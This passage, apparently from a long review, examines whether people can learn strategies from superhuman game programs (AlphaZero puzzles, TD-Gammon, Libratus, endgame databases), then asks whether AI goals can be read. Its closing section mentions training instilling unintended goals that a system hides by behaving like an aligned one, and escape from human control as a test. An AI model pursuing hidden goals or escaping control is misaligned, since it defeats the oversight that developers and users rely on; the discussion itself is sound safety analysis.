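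Schut and colleagues' main line shows why the pawn matters. After the bishop retreats, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black then plays 12...Ng4, uncovering an attack on the queen. White takes the knight with 13.hxg4 and gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White is better if the pawn is on h6, which leaves Black's king vulnerable, but lost if it is still on h7.

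In another, quite different-looking puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero played 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice the b-pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster also missed this move but, after seeing it, explained that it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and supports the later pawn advance, which the player called "not natural". This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

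The blogger doubts that the grandmaster lacked a concept here. Strong players are familiar with the idea of provoking a weakness, and they may miss 9.Bg5 only because they don't see 13.hxg4 four moves later. A simpler argument for 9.Bg5 is that after 9.Be3, Black can exchange a pair of knights and prepare to push the f-pawn, a plan that is less effective with the pawn on h6. Comparing such ideas is often harder than thinking of them, and AlphaZero's advantage may be mainly in calculation.

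This is a good explanation of why the grandmaster missed the move, but not of the later improvement. Looking through a dozen solutions doesn't improve a player's ability to calculate, but it can change which moves the player thinks are worth calculating, and that is a kind of knowledge. Showing grandmasters the position after 12...Ng4, once with the pawn on h6 and once on h7, could distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to calculate. If they judged both positions correctly, they already had the knowledge and had failed to look far enough ahead.

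### A concept that a grandmaster did not learn

The preprint also describes a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance to g4 in one puzzle but rejected its move, 18.a4, in a later puzzle for the same concept.

Schut and colleagues say that overthinking and differences in difficulty between puzzles may have influenced the scores. They also acknowledge that one prototype was a poor example of its concept. But the player may never have had the concept at all. There can be many good reasons to push a pawn to g4, and someone who finds the move for one of them has no reason to find a pawn move on the opposite side of the board. Nobody has described the concept in a way that explains why the two moves belong together.

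Four puzzles per phase are also too few to conclude much about a single concept. A player with a steady 40% chance of solving each puzzle would quite often get two right in one phase and one in the next by chance.

### Checking the reported standard error

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary if the experiment were repeated with other concepts and puzzles. The reported gain is about seven standard errors above zero, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone.

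The paper's own totals rule out a standard error that small. The team has not published the 13 separate changes, but they must add up to 11 puzzles, with 8 positive, 3 zero and 2 negative. The least spread-out set of whole numbers that fits is:

- five concepts with a gain of 2
- three with a gain of 1
- three with no change
- two with a loss of 1

The squared distances of these numbers from their average add up to 15.7. Dividing by 12 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.14 puzzles, and dividing that by √13 gives a standard error of 0.32. Any other set of changes that fits the totals would give a larger standard error. The paper does not include this calculation, and it is unclear where the figure of 0.12 came from. The square of the corrected standard error is at least 0.10, so the team may have reported the square by mistake.

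The standard error is at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If the 13 concepts are independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it is far weaker than one would think from the published figure. A cruder test, based only on the direction of each change, gives even weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten concepts would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

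The differences between concepts could be due to luck, so they don't show that some concepts were learnable and others weren't. If the players' chance of solving a puzzle had risen from 25% to 47% for every concept, then with four puzzles in each phase, luck alone would have produced, on average, 8.1 concepts with a rise in score, 3.0 with no change and 1.9 with a fall. The study found 8, 3 and 2. Schut and colleagues take the split as a sign that people could learn most of the concepts, but the two on which scores fell may have been just as learnable as the others.

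### What else could have raised the scores

If the players had learned something general about the test, we would also expect an equal gain on every concept. By the end of phase 2, each had seen at least 12 puzzles in which the answer was often a quiet or strange-looking move. Suppose a player had scored 25% and, on another quarter of the puzzles, had narrowed the choice to two moves but wrongly chosen the more natural one. Choosing the stranger move in those cases would raise the score to 50% without the player learning any new concept, as long as the player lost no correct answers elsewhere.

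Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, which they call priming. They think it is less of a problem with top players, who routinely look for moves that are not obvious. The requirement of correct reasoning should also have excluded some lucky choices. But these players had found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves in phase 1, so their usual search for such moves was not enough. The weaker AlphaZero had also improved on random positions after training on the prototypes, which the psychology of grandmasters cannot explain.

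The four players studied different concepts, so the team could have tested each player on the others' concepts as a control. A larger gain on the concepts a player had studied would suggest that learning those concepts helped, while equal gains on both would suggest priming.

Other researchers have used such designs to study chess teaching. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave people 30 puzzles, 10 with no advice, 10 with a strategy written by a person and 10 with one written by a language model. They rotated the sets between participants so that each puzzle appeared in every condition and an easy set could not favour one of them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes lessons on two basic tactics, forks and pins, and includes a group that received no explanations and another that received placebo explanations. A placebo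 group could show whether learners do better with any text next to the solution, regardless of its content.

The scoring is also a problem, because it counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. The team had looked for positions where two superhuman networks disagreed, so the weaker network's preferred move would have counted as a mistake, even though the program that uses that network would beat any of the four players. Some of the grandmasters' wrong answers may have been nearly as good as AlphaZero's, and the paper does not say how much worse each one was.

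AlphaZero's move may not be the best one for a player who can't follow it up as AlphaZero would. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 chess club players did better with advice that allowed for the moves people were likely to play next than with advice that assumed perfect play. Grandmasters need less help of this kind, but a queen sacrifice that depends on accurate play for the next 20 moves could still be a poor choice for them. The study did not test whether its participants played better afterwards.

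### Concepts without names

Schut and colleagues can explain what AlphaZero's moves do in each puzzle much more easily than they can explain what the puzzles have in common. They describe the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 as exploiting tactical motifs, based on the opponent's weaknesses, to achieve strategic and preventive aims. This description would fit a large share of good chess moves, and they acknowledge that what the puzzles share may not be obvious.

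The researchers built a graph that connects the new concept vectors with known ones. It linked the concept behind 9.Bg5 to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of how the concept relates to known ones, but a player could not use them to find the move.

The study offers much stronger evidence that players could apply AlphaZero's ideas than that anyone could explain them. The grandmasters gave sensible reasons for individual moves, but the team did not ask them what the puzzles had in common, and had no answer of its own to compare with any they might have given.

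*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) interprets the results as showing that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable", and argues that people will need new words for such concepts. A word would help players discuss a concept, but it can't show that they all mean the same thing by it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a suitable test, in which people see new positions and say whether the concept is present. AlphaZero's vector for the concept would supply the correct answers. The test would measure whether people recognise the concept itself, without giving them credit for finding a good move for another reason.

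### The effect of choosing teachable concepts

The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed both filters, so their results don't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

The rejection of 97.6% of the vectors does not mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human reach. Many of the rejected vectors probably represented no real concept, since a vector can be found to fit almost any position. Others may have represented ideas that weaker versions of AlphaZero already had, and that people may have too. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity and explain a plan on their own, so it could have missed AlphaZero's best ideas if they combine several concepts.

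An idea that one neural network can teach another may not be suitable for teaching people. The weaker AlphaZero had the same design as its teacher and could adjust its network over 50 rounds of training, whereas a grandmaster saw only four examples. It is encouraging that the players improved at all after so few.

The results suggest that people can learn to apply some of the ideas that AlphaZero has and they lack, once researchers have selected ideas that are easy to teach. Even this conclusion assumes that priming did not cause most of the gain. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept.

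### A larger experiment with a simpler strategy

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with other grandmasters. Schut and colleagues could not release AlphaZero's code or games, but they published all the puzzles, so another team could run the teaching part with a control group. It could also repeat the search for concepts on Leela Chess Zero, whose networks are public. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses newer methods to split a Leela network's computation into separate features.

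The best evidence from a controlled experiment comes from a much simpler game. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people make ten moves through a network in which each link between nodes added or subtracted points. Players who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, but those who accepted three early losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650. A small learning program discovered this strategy within five minutes of training.

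The researchers arranged the players in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. Everyone in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' scores but not which of them were human.

In the groups without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy. In all 15 groups with programs, people learned it in the next generation, and in nine of them it survived to the last generation, long after the programs had gone. Every network was new to the player, so copying a route would not have worked. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of these groups also described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the other groups.

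Brinkmann and colleagues had the control group that the grandmaster study lacked, but the lesson in their experiment was far easier. "Accept early losses to reach bigger rewards" fits in one sentence, whereas Schut and colleagues could not put their concept into words. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues had trouble finding a strategy of suitable difficulty. People discovered the simple ones without help, and they could not learn or pass on those that required long, exact sequences of moves. AlphaZero's plans in the published puzzles look closer to these harder strategies.

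### Putting an engine's preference into words

Language models could help by describing what an engine's moves have in common. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) devised a way to test such descriptions. They showed a language model positions that followed Stockfish's best move and positions that followed a weaker one. The model had to write a rule, as a short program, that was true of the first group and false of the second.

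The researchers then tested each rule on 24 new positions. Eight came from good play after the best move and eight from the weaker move. The last eight came from lines that began with the best move but then threw away the advantage. This third group helped identify rules that described only superficial features of the position. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups in one case, but was also true of positions where the advantage had gone. Each rule's score was its accuracy on the group where it was least accurate.

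Even very capable models did badly when simply asked for an explanation. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of general rules, testing every proposed rule on 200,000 positions, and choose rules from the library to explain a particular move. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models. The method also improved all eight models' scores in Go.

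Fifteen titled chess players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the new kind 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the preference may be due to chance. The comparison also didn't test whether the players learned from the explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which an explanation must help people perform better on new problems than studying examples alone would. In its experiment on teaching a strategy for choosing informative tests, explanations written by language models did not meet that standard.

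*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) instead presents QUEEN, a model that chooses a move and then gives its reasoning in words. This way, one program doesn't have to explain another's choice, though the reason a program states may not be what produced the move.

The rules that Press and Golubev found describe what makes a position good and are not meant to reproduce the engine's reasoning. They started as a language model's suggestions, which mostly use familiar ideas such as extra material, a pair of bishops or an exposed king. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's network and found directions in it that they could not name. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking a language model for a rule that fits all the published puzzles for one of AlphaZero's concepts. A short rule that also picked out new examples would give players something to learn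 besides the moves. Repeated failure to find one would be some evidence that the concept has no simple description in terms chess players already use.

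## Backgammon, poker and chess endgames: easier and harder lessons

Human experts have found some of the strategies that programs use much easier to learn than others. Backgammon experts changed their opening moves within a few years of first playing against one program. Poker professionals adopted some of a program's bets but play simplified versions of its strategy. Computers have been able to play certain chess endgames perfectly for decades, but no human can reproduce that play.

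### TD-Gammon and the experts

In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers along a track of 24 points according to the roll of two dice, then takes them off the board. Two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there. A lone checker on a point is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken any checkers off wins a gammon, which counts double.

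*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated each side's chances of winning a normal game or a gammon, and always played the move with the best expected result. After each move, training shifted its estimates for earlier positions towards its estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, training shifted them towards the actual result. The network started with random moves, so its first games could last thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 or 60.

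A version of TD-Gammon given only the positions of the checkers became about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier network, which was trained on expert games. The stronger versions that played human experts also used features Tesauro had designed by hand, so the strategies they found weren't entirely independent of human knowledge.

TD-Gammon was not clearly superhuman when experts began to learn from it. It lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991, 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and later 1 point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. But Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, thought its judgement in complicated positions was far better than his own. People could still outplay it by calculating in some technical positions.

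This is nearly the reverse of a traditional chess engine. Each turn in backgammon has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves per roll, which made deep search impractical. TD-Gammon therefore looked only at its own move and the reply. Its advantage came from judging positions, which human players also have to do.

### How to play an opening 4-1

Backgammon players number the points from 24 down to 1 in the direction their own checkers move. With an opening roll of 4-1, experts usually used the 4 to move a checker from point 13 to point 9, but they disagreed with TD-Gammon about how to play the 1.

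For about 30 years, nearly all expert backgammon players had "slotted" by moving a checker from point 6 to point 5. This leaves a lone, exposed checker (a "blot") on a valuable point, which the player hopes to cover next turn. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to "splitting" the two rearmost checkers by moving one of them from point 24 to point 23.

In 1992, Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon that included its rollouts of the two plays, the slot and the split. As Tesauro and Galperin explain, a rollout estimates a position's expected value by having a program play it to the end many times with different dice. The rollouts favoured the split. A few top players tried it and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

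A later program, GNU Backgammon, supplied more precise values. For *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, it played out each option 46,656 times:

| Play with 4-1 | Games won | Gammons won | Gammons lost | Equity in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split (24/23, 13/9) | 49.84% | 14.05% | 13.48% | +0.0024 |
| Slot (13/9, 6/5) | 50.00% | 14.14% | 14.48% | −0.0063 |

The slot wins slightly more games than the split but loses a gammon one percentage point more often. It also loses slightly more backgammons, which are rare and count triple. Players can therefore explain why they split and apply that reason elsewhere. If a gammon counts no more than an ordinary loss, as happens at some scores in a match, they should slot.

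The split is worth only 0.0087 points more than the slot. A player opens with 4-1 about once in 30 games, so choosing the split gains one point in roughly 3,400 games. To detect the difference from results alone, players would need about 200,000 games with each option. The tournament successes that attracted other players to the split were therefore almost no evidence that it was better. The rollouts were much better evidence, and players only had to remember which of two moves to play.

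### The roll on which experts changed back

TD-Gammon's rollouts also favoured the split for an opening 2-1, and many players took it up. Keith (2006), in *Backgammon Openings*, surveyed games played on an internet server between 1994 and 2004, mostly by advanced players and experts. With an opening 4-1, they split in 74.5% of games and slotted in 20.3%; with 2-1, they split in 60.1% and slotted in 35.6%. The slot remained more common online than Tesauro's description of tournament play would lead one to expect.

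GNU Backgammon later rated the slot above the split for 2-1, at +0.0088 points against +0.0045. Keith reports that by 2006 most experts favoured slotting again. Players who had switched to the split because of earlier rollouts had probably given up a slightly better play.

Slotting is riskier with a 4-1 than with a 2-1 because more of the opponent's rolls hit a blot. After a 4-1 slot, 15 of the 36 possible rolls hit the blot on point 5 and four others hit the one on point 9, for a total of 19. After a 2-1 slot, the player's other blot is on point 11, and the only roll that hits it, 6-4, also hits the one on point 5, so the total stays at 15. Keith adds that a checker on point 9 already gives the player many ways to make a good point next turn, so there is less need to risk slotting with a 4-1.

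Someone who had learned only that "the computer splits" could not have told which of the two rolls was more likely to be an exception. The dice count would have suggested 2-1, but not conclusively, because it doesn't measure how much a player loses when hit. Keith also notes that the gap for 4-1 has been shrinking as programs improve, and that the slot may one day be the better play there too.

TD-Gammon's more valuable lessons probably came later in the game. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three leading commentators approved. TD-Gammon instead moved both rear checkers up to point 17, giving up the chance to make a blocking point. In its rollout, this play gained nearly a tenth of a point, about eleven times the gain from splitting with 4-1. Tesauro says that experts came to value point 17 more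 highly in general, which would mean they applied the idea beyond this one position. His evidence is expert opinion, and the estimate of the gain came from the same program that proposed the play.

General lessons of this kind matter because players cannot memorise much beyond the first move. There are 15 opening rolls, but the standard tables list 630 combinations of an opening play and a reply roll. In *Rough and Ready Rules for Rookies*, Reichert (2021) replaced those tables with a short set of rules and two flowcharts. Reichert accepted lower accuracy than the tables to make the rules short enough to learn.

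### How often to bluff

Poker adds a difficulty that backgammon doesn't have, because the best strategy may require a player to act differently in identical situations. Such a strategy, called a mixed strategy, gives each possible action a probability.

Ann and Bob are playing the last round of betting, with $100 in the pot. Ann is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Bob's hand beats only the worthless one. Ann can bet $100 or check, which means not betting. If she checks, the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by paying $100 to see her hand.

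If a share q of Ann's bets are bluffs, Bob's call wins $200 with probability q and loses $100 otherwise. His average gain from calling is:

200q − 100(1 − q)

This is zero when q is one third. Ann should therefore bet with all her strong hands and half of her worthless ones, which makes one bet in three a bluff. Bob should call half the time. Ann's bluffs then win $100 as often as they lose $100, and her strong hands win $150 on average, so she averages $75 over all her hands.

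Suppose instead that Ann bluffed with every worthless hand. Once Bob noticed, he could call every time and hold her average down to $50. If she never bluffed and Bob noticed that, he could fold every time, and she would again average $50.

The same calculation works for other bet sizes. If Ann bets b dollars, bluffs should make up b / (100 + 2b) of her bets, and Bob should call with probability 100 / (100 + b).

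| Bet into a $100 pot | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often Bob calls | Average won with a strong hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 25% | 67% | $133 |
| $100 | 33% | 50% | $150 |
| $200 | 40% | 33% | $167 |
| $10,000 | 49.8% | 1% | $199 |

Poker players call a bet larger than the pot an overbet. In this example, larger bets always earn Ann more, provided she bluffs often enough for the size of the bet. This depends on Bob never holding the best hand. If he sometimes held it, he would call a $10,000 bet with that hand and fold the others, and Ann could lose a lot of money.

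### What professionals took from Libratus

Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at poker in January 2017. They played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet all their chips at any time.

Libratus worked out how often to take each action by playing a simplified version of poker against itself many times, increasing the probability of actions that would have done better. During a hand, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. Dharna and colleagues mistakenly describe it as based on a neural network.

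In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Brown recalls that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

Good players had long avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players, who go all-in for no reason. Brown says that overbets were one of the main things the professionals planned to use more after the match, and that they have since become much more popular at high stakes. He stresses that they work only in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. If a player overbet only with strong hands and never as a bluff, opponents would soon stop calling.

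In ordinary poker, players see an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. After each day of this match, the professionals received a record of every hand Libratus had held, so they could check which hands it bluffed with. They still lost, which suggests that seeing the program's choices was not enough to work out a counter-strategy in the time they had.

Brown's account is plausible, but he built the program, and he gives no figures for the change. Professionals could also have learned about overbets without Libratus, from commercial solvers, which compute near-optimal strategies for situations a user enters and had been on sale since 2015. Online poker sites keep records of millions of hands, so researchers with access to them could count overbets before and after January 2017. They could also check whether players who overbet more had added the right number of bluffs, which would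 be much better evidence that those players had applied the idea than the number of overbets alone.

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program, beat professionals at six-player poker. It often opened a round of betting after calling in the previous round, which many players had considered a mistake. Darren Elias, one of its opponents, thought its main strength was its mixed strategies, and said most people could not randomise so consistently.

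### Why poker players simplify

A solver's full strategy is far too large to memorise. There are 1,326 two-card starting hands and 22,100 sets of the first three shared cards. For each combination, the solver may give separate probabilities for checking and for several bet sizes, and these change after every action and new card.

Players therefore group similar situations together, study one or two bet sizes, and replace many of the solver's mixed strategies with a single action. This often loses them little money. When an optimal strategy mixes two actions, both have the same average value against an opponent who also plays optimally. Always choosing one of them loses money only if the opponent notices and adjusts.

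A player can also get the right overall frequency without making a random choice. If Ann bluffs with a worthless hand only when its higher card is red, she will bluff with about half of her worthless hands. Bob can't see her cards, so to him this looks the same as tossing a coin.

Results at the table are a poor guide to whether such a simplification works. In six-player online games, the standard deviation of a player's winnings is typically about 100 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. A change that gained one big blind per 100 hands would need about four million hands to be clearly distinguishable from luck. Solvers give faster feedback because a player can enter the simplified strategy and calculate how much the best possible opponent would win against it.

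Players may also simplify a strategy because they dislike its risks. Dharna and colleagues give an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. The expert Markus Zijlstra studied Diplodocus, a program for a version of the game without conversation. When under attack, Zijlstra now does as Diplodocus did and heads for more defensible areas instead of giving priority to the home territory. Zijlstra also suspects that the program's full opening as Germany, which stakes the game on an alliance with France, would improve experienced players' average results, but won't play it. The remaining obstacle is that Zijlstra hates the thought of throwing away a game that might otherwise have gone well, rather than a failure to understand the strategy.

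### Perfect play without a plan

An endgame database lists the result of every position with a given set of chess pieces. To build one, a program starts with all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks each position where White can checkmate in one move, then each position where every Black move leads to a marked position, and keeps working backwards in this way until no more positions qualify. White cannot force a win from the positions left unmarked. The database also gives the best moves and the number of moves to the goal, which may be checkmate or winning a piece.

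An endgame database stores a separate answer for each position, whereas AlphaZero's network had to represent positions in a way that would also work for ones it had never seen. The database therefore has no learned concepts, and no internal activity that researchers could probe for them, so people have to work out any plan from the moves.

Queen against rook proved harder than the routine win described in textbooks. Ken Thompson's database showed that the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could do it within 50 moves against the database's defence, but he failed. The database defended with moves that people would have rejected, such as sending the rook far from its king. After studying the ending, Browne tried again from another position and captured the rook on the fiftieth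 move.

Two bishops against a knight was much harder to learn. Since the nineteenth century, experts had believed that the knight's side could often draw by setting up a refuge near a corner. In 1983, Thompson's database showed that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight. John Roycroft, a British authority on endgame studies, tried to master this ending in the mid-1980s using the database's analysis. He learned a good deal but could not reliably win against the best defence.

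A player can describe the win in outline. The bishops and king drive the defender out of the refuge, prevent a new refuge in another corner, force the defending king to the edge and win the knight. But this outline leaves many possible moves at each stage, and a natural-looking move can let the defender return to safety. Roycroft's result shows that an expert can have perfect answers to any question about a position and still not find a method in them, though a result from one person and one ending doesn't prove that nobody could learn to win this ending.

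John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, had more success. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books based on endgame databases. He looked for positions in which only one move wins, and for those in which either side would be worse off having to move. He compared positions that differ only slightly to find where the result changed, then looked for a rule to explain it. Nunn supplied the concepts himself and used the database to find the exceptions to each rule.

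Computers can also extract rules that are of little use to people. In the late 1970s, Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that turns a large collection of examples into a branching series of questions. It produced accurate rules for parts of the rook-against-knight ending, but chess players found them very hard to follow. A set of rules can be much smaller than the database and still contain no idea a player would recognise.

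Some wins seem to have no usable plan. In 1991, Lewis Stiller found a position with rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to win a piece or give checkmate. A later database of seven-piece endings contains a forced checkmate that takes 549 moves. People cannot see any progress during most of such a win. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would play Stiller's endings no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

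### Length, feedback and rules

| Strategy | Length | Best feedback available | Rules a person can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon opening | One turn | Rollouts | One play for each roll |
| Poker overbet | One bet, prepared over a whole hand | Solvers | A short principle, with approximate frequencies |
| Queen against rook | Up to 31 moves | Exact | A method with difficult exceptions |
| Two bishops against knight | Up to 66 moves | Exact | An outline of the stages |
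| Longest known wins | Hundreds of moves | Exact | None known |

Good feedback clearly isn't enough to make a strategy learnable. All three kinds of chess endgame have exact answers, which are far better feedback than a poker player gets, yet the endgames range from learnable to hopeless. Feedback still matters when the gain from a strategy is small, because ordinary results could not have shown that the backgammon split or a simplified poker strategy worked.

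Longer strategies are harder to learn, partly because one wrong move may undo the previous twenty. But a long strategy can be manageable if it divides into stages with recognisable goals. Checkmate with a bishop and knight against a lone king can take 33 moves, slightly more than a queen can need to win a rook, and club players learn it from books. They drive the king first to the edge and then to the correct corner, using a standard manoeuvre that they can practise separately. The method is still easy to forget under pressure. Anna Ushenina, then the women's world champion, failed to deliver this checkmate in a tournament game in 2013.

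A strategy is therefore much easier to learn if it can be reduced to rules that people can follow and that keep most of its value. The early 3-3 invasion in Go meets this condition fairly well, since it is a short sequence with a reason that players can state. The concepts taught to the four grandmasters do not yet meet it, because nobody has found a rule that covers the puzzles for any one concept. Researchers could measure how much value a proposed rule loses by having a program follow it and comparing the results with those of the full strategy. They would then need to test whether people can follow the rule.

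## What learnable strategies suggest about reading an AI's goals

People have learned some of the strategies that superhuman game programs use, and some researchers hope they will also be able to work out the goals of advanced AI systems. This matters for AI safety because training can give a system a goal that its developers did not intend, and the system may behave the same way during training as one with the intended goal. A terminal goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, such as winning a chess game, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it, such as trapping a bishop.

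### The hopeful argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Systems trained without human examples still form many concepts that people recognise.
2. People can learn some of the concepts they lack.
3. A system's goals are built from the same kinds of concepts as its strategies.
4. People should therefore be able to read a superhuman system's goals, at least with effort.

This version combines claims from several researchers, who may not accept all of it. Chess offers good evidence that programs form recognisable concepts, since probes found king safety and other familiar ideas inside AlphaZero. The evidence that people can learn a program's unfamiliar concepts is weaker. Four grandmasters improved after studying some, but they studied only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero had already learned.

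The games offer almost no evidence that people could read a system's goals in the same way. DeepMind chose AlphaZero's goal and built it into the training, so nobody had to find it inside the network.

### Olah, Wentworth and Kim

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarized the thinking of Olah, who then led an OpenAI team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Olah expected networks to become harder to interpret as they grew more capable, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones lack the capacity for the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite match anything real. More capable models have clearer concepts. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected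 this trend to last until about human level, after which the concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien.

A superhuman Go program should already be past that peak. In the comments on Hubinger's post, someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve. Olah called his answer "wild speculation", but thought the program must have abstractions that Go players lack, and hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected concepts beyond human level to take more and more work to master, but to be extremely useful to anyone who did. The grandmasters' results are compatible with this guess, though four players are too few to test it. Hubinger was more optimistic about the far end of the curve, because people might read alien concepts with help from other AI systems.

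In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect shared concepts. Most details of a system, he observes, don't matter far away from it. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on the other side of the room takes little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth hypothesizes that very different minds will settle on the same summaries because the world, not the mind, determines which details matter elsewhere.

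Chess has at least one good example. The count of pieces, weighted by value, summarizes a position compactly and helps predict the result dozens of moves later, and AlphaZero arrived at roughly the values that beginners learn. But the hypothesis is about which concepts a system has, and a system can have a concept without pursuing it. A chess engine needs an accurate model of its opponent's aims, which it uses to block them.

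Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the grandmaster experiment, makes a more modest case. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Kim has redirected her interpretability research towards passing at least some of a network's knowledge to people. She borrows the "zone of proximal development" from the study of teaching, meaning what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Researchers using this approach can teach people something from a network without understanding all of it. That makes sense for chess, where a player who learns a tenth of what AlphaZero knows is better off. Partial knowledge is less useful for safety, because the part people haven't understood could include the goal that matters.

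### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that AI systems do not build their thoughts from the concepts people use. Even if people could work out what the numbers inside a network like GPT-3 represent, he expects that very little of it would translate into human thinking. He offers no measurements of GPT-3 to support this judgement.

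Lomasov and colleagues did measure how detectable human concepts were in a chess network, and found them harder to detect in late layers than in early ones. They conclude that the network becomes less human-like in its thinking as it becomes more capable at chess. However, they compared layers of a single network, not weaker networks with stronger ones, so their result can't show what happens as systems become more capable. Olah's curve and Yudkowsky's argument are both about that change.

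A direct test would apply the same probes to a series of game networks ranging from amateur strength to far beyond human strength. McGrath and colleagues came close to this by probing AlphaZero as it trained, and they saw no general loss of human concepts. But their probes could not have detected non-human concepts forming alongside the human ones.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, argued in a later review of Hubinger's post that people may be unable to find a system's concepts in its network, even if those concepts are easy to understand. Human concepts are easy for humans to understand, yet neuroscientists can't recover most of them from the wiring of a brain. Filan pointed out that people had learned a lot from Go engines' moves and win probabilities, but he knew of no new Go knowledge from the engines' internals. The final stage of a Go game has an exact mathematical theory,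 but as far as he knew, nobody had found out whether the engines had learned it.

The grandmaster experiment partly answers Filan for chess, because the researchers used AlphaZero's internal activity to choose the puzzles. But the players learned from the moves in those puzzles and never saw the concept vectors. Someone looking for a goal that has not yet affected a system's behaviour would have no such moves to learn from.

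Physicists may face a similar difficulty. Newsroom America reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks new tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Olah and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about how much effort it would take to translate alien concepts. Krenn and Olah seem to disagree less about whether such concepts will appear.

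### Why a game is an easier case

When Sadler and Regan asked why AlphaZero pushed its h-pawn, they could assume the program was trying to win, which ruled out most explanations. They only had to find out how pushing the pawn helped, so every goal they inferred was a means to winning.

Even a small mistake about an AI's terminal goal can make good moves look bad. AlphaGo often gave up points when it was well ahead, which looked careless to people who judged play by the margin. The moves made sense once people remembered that DeepMind had trained it to win by any margin. Without that information, observers could have concluded that AlphaGo was weak in the endgame, or that it was trying to keep games close.

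People can also check an explanation of a move by playing on. If the h-pawn is strong because it traps the bishop, it should be weaker when the bishop has another way out, and an engine can test that in seconds. A claim about an AI's terminal goal is hard to check unless the system has to choose between that goal and the one its developers intended. For a powerful system, the most informative test might be a real chance to escape human control, which nobody can safely offer.

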